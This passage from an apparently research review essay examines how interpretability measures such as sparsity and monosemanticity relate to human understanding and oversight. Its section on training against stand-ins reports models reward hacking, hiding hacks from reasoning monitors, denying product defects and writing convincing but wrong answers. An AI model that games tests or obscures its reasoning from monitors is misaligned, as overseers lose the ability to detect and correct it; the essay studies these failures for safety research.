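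The study also makes Goodfire's model look less sparse. Goodfire kept about 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts and all of those in a shared expert, which processes every token. With the shared expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12%.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router. When the researchers sorted the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't yet run this check on Goodfire's model, and they warn that the result may not carry over because its router works differently.

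Share and count can also disagree when researchers count something desirable. *Do neurons specialize more as models grow larger?* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) tracked neurons that behave similarly in independently trained models. Larger models had more of these neurons, and the neurons were more monosemantic, but they made up a smaller share of the total. Larger models therefore look easier to understand by count and harder by share, the reverse of the sparsity results.

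Working memory limits how many items a person can hold, whatever percentage of the total they make up. Psychologists measure this limit in chunks, which are units that a person remembers as a single item. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) compares two leading estimates, about four chunks and about seven. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments in which people who couldn't silently rehearse a list recalled about three chunks however long it was. A person who recalls three words is holding the same number whether the list had six words (50%) or twelve (25%).

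By that standard, the largest Gemma 3 model is about 20 times harder to follow than the smallest, even though it uses a smaller share of its neurons. The share is still useful for tasks such as estimating how much of a model's computation could be skipped.

Neither model is close to the human limit, but people can extend that limit by grouping items. In the memory experiments, a pair of words that people had learned well together counted as one chunk. Fitting 286,000 neurons into seven chunks would require about 41,000 neurons per chunk. *The Expert Strikes Back* proposes a similar grouping, with researchers treating a whole expert as one interpretable module. As with SAE features, far fewer neurons may matter to any one answer.

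## Experiments comparing the measures with human understanding

If the stand-ins work, people should do better with models and features that score well on them. Researchers have tested this for sparsity, length and monosemanticity by varying or measuring one of these properties and recording how people perform.

### Two inputs or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four online experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions. Only the presentation of the model varied. It used either two of the facts or all eight, and participants either saw its weights or didn't. The two-input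 model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, 998 people used one of these four versions. They practised on ten apartments, then guessed what the model would predict for new ones. People who could see the two weights made the smallest errors, by almost 0.9 standard deviations (a rough estimate from the test statistics). People who could see all eight weights made the largest errors, even compared with people who saw no weights.

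This supports the memory argument for sparsity, since most people can apparently hold two weights in mind but not eight. In a pilot for a later experiment, people who had seen the two weights estimated prices close to the model's before seeing its prediction, probably because they had learned the weights.

Seeing the weights did not help people notice the model's mistakes. One of the last apartments in the test had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model valued it at about $1.5 million because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The difference was small, about 0.2 standard deviations, but it appeared again, at about 0.3, in a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices.

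Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, 800 people used the two-input model, and half of them saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model. With it, seeing the weights made no clear difference. The researchers call the problem information overload, but the model showed only two weights, so even a very sparse explanation may distract people from the case they are judging.

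The weights did help the researchers, who read them to see what the model would overvalue and designed the three-bathroom apartment accordingly. An overseer who audits a model at leisure is in much the same position as the researchers, while one who reviews its decisions one at a time is more like the participants.

### Length, new concepts and repetition

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured which ways of lengthening an explanation slow people down. They wrote sets of if-then rules for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, so that participants would have no prior knowledge of the subject. Participants used the rules to make a recommendation, to check one, or to say whether a change to the alien's situation would affect whether the recommendation suited it. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the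 answers of the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take unusually long over an answer.

The table gives the average extra time for a correct answer.

| Change to the rules | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more item in each rule's recommendation | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Defining new concepts on separate lines instead of inside the rules | 13.0 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
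| One more repetition of a condition | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

New concepts had clear effects in both settings. After correction for the number of tests, length had clear effects in only one setting, and repetition in neither. None of the changes clearly affected accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed.

These results are a problem for description length as a measure of understanding. Defining a concept once and then using its name is a standard way to shorten a description, but here it made people slower. The result might be different for a concept that people use every day, since participants in this study used each definition for only one question before moving on to another alien. But for someone meeting an explanation for the first time, a new concept added as much time as five or six extra lines. A label for an SAE feature may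 also introduce a new concept, which is a reason to count the unfamiliar labels in an explanation as well as measure its total length.

People do not always understand shorter explanations better. Lage and colleagues cite two studies which found that larger models can be more interpretable, and one by Kulesza and colleagues in which more complete explanations helped people understand a recommendation system accurately. The doctors who preferred longer decision trees may therefore have had a good reason. However, Lage and colleagues also cite a study in which very detailed explanations from a clinical support system increased users' trust and made them rely on the system too much.

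### Ratings and scores for individual features

Human ratings were part of the early evidence for preferring SAE features to neurons. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had raters describe units in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and rate each unit's interpretability from 0 to 100.

| How the researchers chose the units | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
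| At random | 52.8 | 32.6 |
| Most important for making a verb agree with its subject | 62.3 | 30.2 |
| Most important for telling someone's profession from a biography | 81.5 | 36.0 |

Marks and colleagues recruited their raters from an online group of machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, although they call the raters crowdworkers. Raters judged how clear a unit seemed, but nobody tested whether the descriptions were right. Raters often named a subject, such as politics, and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns.

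The comparison also has little bearing on the 2026 dispute over neurons, in which Cammarata and others defend the hidden units inside feed-forward layers. The "neurons" in this study were instead single coordinates of a layer's output or of the residual stream.

For image models, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, turned monosemanticity into a number and then compared it with people's judgements. Let aₙ be a unit's activation on image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let sₙₘ be the similarity of images n and m according to a second network. The monosemanticity score is the average similarity over all pairs of images, with more weight on pairs that both activate the unit strongly:

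MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

(The formula in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead. A unit that responds to few images could then never score close to 1, as some do, so the researchers presumably used the weighted average that they describe in words.)

They then put 1,000 questions to 71 people online and collected three answers to each. Each question showed two sets of 16 images, with each set containing the images that most strongly activated one unit. People chose the set whose images looked more alike and more focused on one thing. The majority answer matched the score 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement was 56% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and above 90% when they differed by more than 0.8.

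The 79% figure was calculated as if every size of difference up to 0.9 were equally common, but large differences are rare in practice. Scores for features in the better SAEs had a standard deviation of about 0.19, so two features picked at random would typically differ by about 0.2. At that difference, people agreed with the score roughly two times in three. The score is therefore good at separating very clear units from very unclear ones, but much less reliable for choosing between two ordinary features.

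The question also nearly restated the score, since both concern how alike some images look. A person could answer it correctly without knowing what the unit does in the model.

Pach and colleagues report that the best original neurons scored about 0.01, while the best SAE features reached 1.00. Part of this gap probably comes from how the score is calculated. An ordinary neuron has some activation on every image, so after rescaling a typical image might have a weight of around 0.5. Even if the 16 images that activated the neuron most strongly all showed parrots, thousands of unrelated images would outweigh them in the average. A feature therefore scores higher for being sparse as well as for having a single meaning. The people in the study saw only the most strongly activating images, so they could not have noticed the difference.

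For language models, Paulo and Belrose compared automated scores with human accuracy on their intruder test. Across the 105 features in the conference version of their study, human accuracy had a correlation of 0.77 with fuzzing scores, 0.75 with a language model's scores on the same test, and only 0.48 with detection scores. Fuzzing scores therefore share about 59% of their variation with human accuracy (the square of the correlation), and detection scores share about 23%.

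Agreement with the human results also depended on the language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results again matched the human ones well, but the correlation for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was only 0.52 on a subset of 56 features. The two researchers were still the only human participants. They agreed well with each other (0.87) on 40 features, but this is less reassuring than the same agreement between strangers would be.

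### Passing a test by elimination

Before the intruder test, the usual human test for units in image models was a forced choice. Borowski and colleagues introduced it, and Zimmermann and colleagues applied it to nine models. A participant sees some images that strongly activate a unit and some that barely activate it, then picks which of two new images activates it strongly. A participant who guesses should be right half the time.

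Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, suspected that people could pass the test by elimination. If the images that barely activate a unit all show corn, and one of the two new images shows corn, a participant can correctly choose the other while knowing only that the unit isn't a corn detector.

To test this, they replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These contain almost no information about the unit, so people should have scored 50%. The 62 participants tested on ResNet-50, an older image classifier, scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials, and the 46 tested on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, scored 53.6% over 1,840.

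Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, which made ResNet-50 look easier to understand. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the ranking, because ResNet-50 scores 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 scores more than 26 points above its own.

However, the reversal depends on subtracting the baselines. ResNet-50 had less room to improve because its baseline was higher. Dividing each gain by the largest possible gain, as simulatability researchers do, gives 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32, which is practically a tie. The control does establish that a three-point difference on this test is no evidence that one model is easier to understand than another.

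A similar control would be useful for the intruder test, because the randomly highlighted words in the intruder might look out of place even to someone who doesn't know what the feature means.

### Where a feature fires and what it means

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that are not multiple-choice, so participants can't find the answer by elimination. In both, a participant sees an artificial image that strongly activates one SAE feature, the nine real images that activate it most, and heatmaps showing where the feature fires in those images. In the "where" task, the participant then clicks on the place in a new image where the feature should fire. In the "what" task, they write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence in it from 1 to 5.

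The researchers compared six vision transformers. Two were supervised models, trained on images with human labels, and four were foundation models, trained on very large image collections for general use. The researchers trained an SAE on each model. They then chose 559 varied images and took the three features that mattered most to each model's classification of each image, which gave nearly 6,000 different features. They recruited about 440 people and analysed roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their checks.

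Scoring a click takes some care, because some features fire on one small spot and others across half the image. Let p be the share of the image where the feature is weaker than at the click, and let m be the same share for a point of average activation. The score is

p / 2m if p is below m, and ½ + (p − m) / 2(1 − m) otherwise

A click on a point of average activation therefore scores 50 out of 100, and a click on the strongest point scores 100. The researchers treat 50 as chance, but random clicks would average 50 only if m were one half. For a feature that fires on a small spot, m is higher and random clicks would average less. If m were 0.8, for example, they would average 35.

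For the "what" task, the researchers used CLIP, a model that compares text with pictures, to measure how similar a description was to the parts of the images where the feature fired. Chance for this measure, called plausibility, was about 0.19. They also measured agreement, the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

| Model | Training | "Where" score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
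|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B, which is the same size as the foundation models, beat all four on all three measures of understanding. When the researchers rescored the clicks with a different kind of heatmap, ViT-B still came first and DINOv2 and SigLIP still came last. But the choice of features may have helped the supervised models, because all the features mattered for sorting images into ImageNet's human-made categories, and supervised models learn from such categories.

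The results are also informative about sparsity. Every SAE used 38 features for each patch of an image, so L0 was the same throughout, but the "where" score still ranged from 71 to 86. Nor did better reconstruction go with better understanding. The SAE for SigLIP explained 90% of the variance in the model's activations, compared with 72% for ViT-B. The usual way of comparing SAEs, by reconstruction at a fixed L0, would have given no hint of which features people could understand. (That comparison is normally between SAEs trained on one model, however, and these came from different models.)

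The focality of a model's features did predict understanding. Colin and colleagues measured focality on a scale from 0, for a feature that fires evenly across the image, to 1, for one that fires at a single point. Across the six models, it had a correlation of 0.91 with the "where" score, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. The scoring of clicks doesn't explain this, because random clicks would score lower on focal features than on diffuse ones. Focality is a kind of sparsity, but it measures how concentrated one feature's activity is across the image, whereas L0 is the number of features active at a given location.

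Features were also easier to understand in models that agreed with people about broad categories, for example that a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass. The correlations between this agreement and ease of understanding were about 0.85 on one set of human similarity judgements, and between 0.6 and 0.71 on another, where they were not statistically significant. Agreement about finer distinctions, such as how alike two species of butterfly are, made no clear difference. The recovery argument for sparsity also assumes that a model's categories resemble people's, and these results fit that assumption.

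Across six vision models, capability did not correlate significantly with how well people understood the models' features. Colin and colleagues conclude that the two are largely independent, but six models are too few to establish that. With so few, a correlation is significant only if its magnitude exceeds about 0.8. All six correlations between understanding and performance at classifying images or dividing them into regions were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, so more capable vision models may well be harder to understand. DINOv3 is a partial exception, because it is among the most capable of the six and people understood its features about as well as CLIP's. Its developers trained it in a way that promotes local features.

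### Feeling sure and being right

Of the six models, participants were most confident about DINOv2, at 3.68 out of 5, but it came last on the "where" task and on agreement, and second to last on plausibility. Across all six, confidence had a correlation of only about 0.3 with either measure of the descriptions. The differences in confidence were small, so participants were unable to tell which models they understood, rather than simply wrong about DINOv2, and an overseer with the same problem wouldn't know when to ask for help.

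Confidence was a poor guide in the apartment experiments too. In the first, people's confidence in the two-input model with visible weights was a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than in the eight-input model with hidden weights. But they followed the two-input model's predictions no more closely, and the difference in confidence didn't reappear in the second experiment. In the alien experiments, people mostly rated explanations as easier to use when they had answered faster. Lage and colleagues point out that online workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner, which could make them prefer explanations they can use quickly.

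Ratings like those for SAE features in Pythia-70M therefore need a test of accuracy beside them.

### Language models and simpler material

The human experiments differ greatly in how closely their material resembles a modern language model. The table sorts the experiments discussed so far, and a dash means no experiment fits.

| Stand-in | Language models | Image models, small models or hand-written rules |
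|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Researchers' own study of three circuits in a sparse model | Linear models of apartment prices |
| Monosemanticity | Ratings by Marks and colleagues; intruder test by Paulo and Belrose | Image comparisons by Pach and colleagues; "where" and "what" tasks by Colin and colleagues |
| Description length | – | Rules for classifying amoebas; rules for advising aliens |
| Simulatability | Predicting GPT-4's answers from its explanations | Predicting small text and census classifiers |
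| Chain-of-thought faithfulness | Readers' ratings of reasoning and guesses about which sentences matter | – |

Studies of language models have tested simulatability and written reasoning with outside participants. Monosemanticity has also been tested with people, but only with AI researchers. The human evidence for sparsity comes mainly from linear models with at most eight inputs, and the human evidence for description length comes from rules that fit on one screen.

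Results from images may not carry over to text. Someone can see at a glance that nine pictures all show a bird's beak, but may read nine passages about politics without noticing that the feature fires only on plural nouns. A text version of the "where" task would test this directly. People would read a new passage and mark the words on which they expect a feature to fire.

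## Effects of training a model on a stand-in

The human experiments show how closely some stand-ins track understanding, but the researchers never retested people after training a model to score higher on a stand-in. Goodhart's law predicts that such training will weaken the link between the score and understanding. How much it weakens seems to depend on what the training changes and on the easiest way to raise the score.

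### Training the tool and training the model

Training an SAE to be sparse doesn't change the language model's weights, so the model behaves as before. The sparsity penalty may produce a misleading dictionary, as it does with feature absorption, but researchers can train a second dictionary and compare the two. SAE training also doesn't reward task completion, so any gaps that hide misbehaviour arise by accident and not because training favours them.

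Training the model itself on a stand-in changes what people are trying to understand. The same training usually rewards the model for completing tasks, sometimes by means its developers would object to. If it also rewards the model for looking good to an overseer, misbehaviour the overseer can't see may earn the highest total reward. Weight-sparse training changes the model too, but it only limits the number of connections and doesn't penalise anything an overseer might find in them.

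The essay *The Most Forbidden Technique* proposes the rule that developers should train on a model's final output, and never on its reasoning or on the technique they use to inspect it.

### Google's penalised reasoning

Reward hacking means getting a high score in training by a route the developers didn't intend, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. Over the course of training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, but solution characteristics associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks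 the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, and that the 26% increase applies to the number of hacks, which is only roughly what Google measured. Silent hacks would then have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed hacks would have fallen by only a tenth, from 89 to 80. Anyone counting words would have thought that hacking had dropped by more than half.

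In a simplified example, a model earns 1 point if its program passes the tests and loses half a point if its reasoning mentions a shortcut. The shortcut always passes, and honest work passes 40% of the time.

| Strategy | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, openly discussed | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 1 |

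1. Training samples many attempts and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.
2. Without the penalty, open and silent shortcuts earn the same, so a model that tends to think out loud has no reason to stop.
3. The penalty lowers the reward for open shortcuts only, which leaves silent ones with the highest reward.
4. As silent shortcuts become more common, the telltale words disappear and the measure improves.
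5. Honest work still earns less than a silent shortcut, so the shortcuts continue.

A larger penalty wouldn't help, because it would never apply to the silent shortcut. If the shortcut needed so much reasoning that silent attempts passed only 30% of the time, the openly discussed shortcut would earn the highest reward. A monitor could then still see it, and raising the penalty above 0.6 would make honest work the best strategy. This is the necessity argument again, and it suggests that penalising reasoning does the most damage where the misbehaviour is easy.

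Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. But two runs of a small model can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

Baker and colleagues had reported the same pattern in 2025 in an experiment that deliberately applied the pressure. OpenAI summarises their work as showing that models under strong supervision of their reasoning can learn to hide their intent and continue to misbehave.

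### Pressure that developers don't intend

Training a model only on its outputs doesn't fully protect its reasoning from training pressure. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) identifies two reasons. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise and write safe-looking reasoning too. And because the answer depends on the reasoning before it, innocent-looking reasoning can make a safe answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces that reasoning.

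Developers also sometimes expose a model's reasoning to the reward by accident. The forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) reports that a technical error did this in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a smaller, separate error had affected Opus 4.6 earlier.

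It is unclear how much harm this did. One commenter argues that the exposed tasks, mostly computer use and office work, had rewards that the reasoning couldn't affect. Others reply that an automated grader would naturally mark a model down for saying it planned to cheat. Another commenter notes that Opus 4.8 had much less exposure than Opus 4.7, and that Anthropic saw no significant effect on how well the model hid sabotage in tests. Other things changed between those models, so this is only weak evidence that the exposure was harmless. One of the post's writers also suspects that Anthropic's training discourages open reasoning mainly because its models sometimes think in their answers, where the reward applies.

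The post suggests that an easy way to find such errors is to change only the reasoning in finished episodes and see whether the reward changes.

### Whether to train against a monitor

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) tentatively argues that developers should be more open to training on stand-ins for good behaviour, because this can produce good behaviour. It acknowledges that such training also partly favours misbehaviour that nobody can detect.

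*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* gives a simple model of the trade-off. Suppose that of 100 models training might produce, 60 are aligned, 30 are misaligned in a way the monitor catches, and 10 are misaligned in a way it misses. If training against the monitor just eliminates the 30, the chance of an aligned model rises from 60% to 86%, but the chance of an undetected misaligned one also rises, from 10% to 14%. On these assumptions, someone who cares mainly about avoiding catastrophe should almost never train against the monitor.

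The post acknowledges that the calculation leaves out the possibility that training generalises, so that punishing a model for the misbehaviour it shows also removes the rest. Keeping the monitor out of training does not avoid the problem by itself, because a developer who discards every model that fails the monitor's check and trains another until one passes is applying the same filter. The check adds safety only if a failure leads the developer to find and fix the cause.

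### Training for legibility

In two experiments from 2024, researchers trained models to be convincing or easy to check, then tested people. The models are now old, so the effect sizes are mainly of historical interest, but the contrast between the experiments is still useful.

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used prover-verifier games to make solutions to grade-school maths problems easier to check. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards for solutions that the verifier accepted, provided they were correct when it played the "helpful" role and incorrect when it played the "sneaky" role. After each round, the verifier trained on the new solutions, including those it had wrongly accepted.

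The researchers then asked people to judge solutions under a time limit. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get the right answer, time-limited people made nearly twice as many mistakes checking its solutions as they had before that training. Training for legibility limited the gain in correctness, though, since the helpful prover's own accuracy rose only about half as much as that of the model trained only for correctness.

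The researchers trained both provers to win the same verifier's approval. The only difference was that the helpful prover had to win it with right answers and the other with wrong ones. Approval alone therefore did not make a solution trustworthy. The helpful prover was trustworthy because the researchers knew the correct answers and used them to set the reward.

Wen and colleagues trained models on questions about long texts and on programming problems. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model to give answers that people rate highly. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was right. After training, the models were more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. For example, the models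 had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

The benefit of such training may also depend on the reader, since the trained explanations in *Would this change your answer?* (2026) helped only the weaker observers.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) use no monitor or human approval to train a model's reasoning. Instead, they reward the model when its reasoning carries information about its output. They want to raise the mutual information between the two, which measures how far the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output beyond what the prompt already tells them.

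For each prompt x, the model writes n chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for chain zᵢ and output oᵢ is

rᵢ = [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log (1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ)] / |oᵢ|

Here π(o | x, z) is the probability the model gives an output after a particular chain, and |oᵢ| is the output's length. Suppose there are four chains, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain but 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward before dividing by length is ln(0.8/0.3), or 0.98. If the chains were so vague that the output was equally likely after any of them, the reward would be zero.

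This changes the incentive in the shortcut example. If reasoning that looks like honest work sometimes precedes a real solution and sometimes a hack, it predicts the output poorly. The model gets a higher reward for stating the hack in its reasoning, because that predicts the output well.

Anwar and colleagues concentrate training on the least informative three quarters of the chains. They also limit how far the output after a given chain can drift from what the original model would have written. Without that limit, a model could raise its score by giving ordinary words private meanings.

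They tested the method on three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less useful to a monitor. The first, GPT-OSS-120B, had learned to write shorter reasoning. On hard science questions, a language model's rating of how complete and legible that reasoning was had dropped from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, which the model hadn't been trained on, it recovered 24% of the loss.

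The other two models had learned to conceal misbehaviour. A small coding model had been trained against a monitor until its hacks were almost undetectable. A customer-support version of GPT-OSS-120B had learned to deny product defects, and then learned to disguise its reasoning by training on documents that described a monitor.

| Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Programs that hack the tests | 86.3% | 26.6% |
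| Coding | Hacks that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Customer support | Replies that deny a defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer support | Denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Multiplying these figures gives the rate of undetected misbehaviour, which fell from about 85 to 17 in every 100 programs and from about 34 to 2 in every 100 replies about defective products. This is the opposite of what happened in Google's run. But the repair was incomplete, because the monitor still missed most of the remaining hacks, and the customer-support model still denied defects more often than before anyone trained it to, when it did so in only 0.7% of replies.

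The limit on drift had mixed effects. Without it, the monitor caught more of the coding model's hacks but raised false alarms on 20% of the other programs, compared with 4% with the limit. About two thirds of the programs written without the limit were neither hacks nor correct. In customer support, leaving out the limit eliminated the denials.

Anwar and colleagues also trained a model that nobody had deliberately degraded. On all three safety benchmarks they tried, monitors were then better at predicting from the model's reasoning whether its answer would be unsafe. On one benchmark, a monitor's balanced accuracy rose from 60.5% to 70.2%.

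### What shared information doesn't guarantee

An earlier paper by an overlapping team, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, proves that reasoning has to share information with the output if it is to help a monitor at all, but that this isn't enough. Let Z be the reasoning, O the output, X the prompt, and Y the property an overseer cares about, such as whether a program is a hack. Then

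I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

Training raises the left side, but only the first term on the right helps the overseer. If a chain of thought determines a program's variable names but gives no information about whether the program is a hack, it adds only to the second term.

Even information about the right property may be useless to a particular reader. The paper distinguishes two failures. A monitor may be unable to predict the model's behaviour from its reasoning, as when the reasoning is in a private code, or it may predict the behaviour but fail to identify it as misbehaviour. The private code would score perfectly on shared information, and so would reasoning that copied out the answer in advance. The researchers didn't see such copying in their experiments.

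A false explanation can also get the highest score. The refund model's false reason, the 30-day limit, predicts its refusals perfectly, so mentioning the email address would not raise its score. The training rewards reasoning that reveals what the model will do, but an overseer may also need to know why the model does it.

A language model judged the legibility of the reasoning in these experiments, and no people read it. Such judges can rate reasoning as more legible than people do, as one did with DeepSeek-R1's.

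### When training on a stand-in has helped

The successes and failures differ first in how a model could raise its score. Google's model could leave words out, and the models that Wen and colleagues trained could become more persuasive, neither of which required better behaviour. In the successes, leaving words out tended to lower the score for shared information, and a limit on drift made a private code hard to adopt, so being open was one of the easier ways left to score well. A developer considering a new objective could start by listing the ways a model could score well without becoming easier to understand, and checking which of them the training would make easy.

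These studies also depended on being able to check the model's work. Kirchner and colleagues could reward correct solutions because grade-school maths problems have known answers. Mutual information needs no answer key during training, but the researchers still used hidden tests to check whether the coding model had stopped hacking. Google likewise had to examine the solutions to discover that the hacks were continuing. There may be no equivalent of a hidden test for a model's motives, or for work that nobody can check, and a rising score would then be hard to interpret.

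The other check that training does not change is a test with human readers. Only the two 2024 experiments in this section used it, and in one of them people became worse at spotting wrong answers after the model was trained.

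## Evidence that the measures help oversight

For alignment, a stand-in matters mainly if better scores on it lead overseers to catch, explain or correct more faults. Most recent tests of this use a language model as the overseer. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation that tests frontier models before release.

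When a machine catches a fault, oversight has succeeded, but that isn't evidence that a person understands anything. Hong and Roth's explanations helped language models far more than they helped people, so material that helps a machine may do little for a person. A person may still have to decide whether an alarm is real, perhaps from the same material the monitor used.

### SAE features and simple probes

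The easiest way to detect something in a model's activations is to train a probe on activations from texts with and without it. A probe is a small classifier that usually multiplies each number in the activations by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers can use one without understanding the activations or interpreting the probe's thousands of weights. If understandable features help with oversight, a detector made from them should beat an ordinary probe, at least when the task is hard.

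Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. For each question, they trained a probe on only the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the yes and no examples. They compared it with five kinds of probe trained on the raw activations of the same model, usually Gemma-2-9B. A probe's score was the chance that it would rank a random yes example above a random no example, so guessing scores 0.5.

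With enough SAEs to choose from, one of them will beat the ordinary probes on any given question by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used one set of examples to pick the best method for each question and another to score it, both with and without SAE probes among the candidates. When training data were plentiful, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 questions, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average score. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce or one answer was rare, and they failed to beat a simple probe when some of the training labels were wrong.

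They often did worse than a simple probe when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature, which a language model had labelled "mentions of living rooms", scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English. Its score fell to 0.64 on French translations of the texts, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. An overseer who trusted the label would have expected the feature to work in both languages.

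The results also depended on how much effort the researchers put into the ordinary probes. An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used every token in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave SAE probes every token but limited the ordinary probes to the last one, SAE probes did better on 19.6% of questions. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token.

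SAE features did help to find labelling errors in a dataset. One feature fires on ungrammatical text, and its activations conflicted with many of the labels in a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Most of the disputed sentences that the researchers list were ungrammatical. On sentences with wrong labels, this feature alone did considerably better than an ordinary probe. But the researchers later found that an ordinary probe could also expose the labelling errors, so the main advantage of the SAE may have been convenience, since public websites already describe its features and a person can look through several of them for different problems.

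In these experiments, sparser SAEs, those with a lower L0, made worse probes for detection. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate that many public SAEs are too sparse. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that success at probing is only a proxy for usefulness, but it is closer to oversight than reconstruction error is. On this test, understandable features added little to a method that works without human understanding.

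### Interpretability and steering

Features could still be useful for correcting a model. Researchers can use a feature's direction as a steering vector, and if they understand what the feature means, they should know what adding the vector will do.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tests whether more interpretable sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are also more useful for steering. It uses 90 SAEs for three language models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. Each SAE received an automated interpretability score and a steering score. For the steering score, a language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the intended concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is low if any one of them is low.

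The study uses Kendall's τ to compare the two scores. τ is the share of SAE pairs in which the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better, minus the share in which it didn't. τ was 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The association was strongest among the sparsest SAEs and disappeared among the densest:

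| Approximate L0 | τ between interpretability and steering |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and only the first is clearly different from zero.

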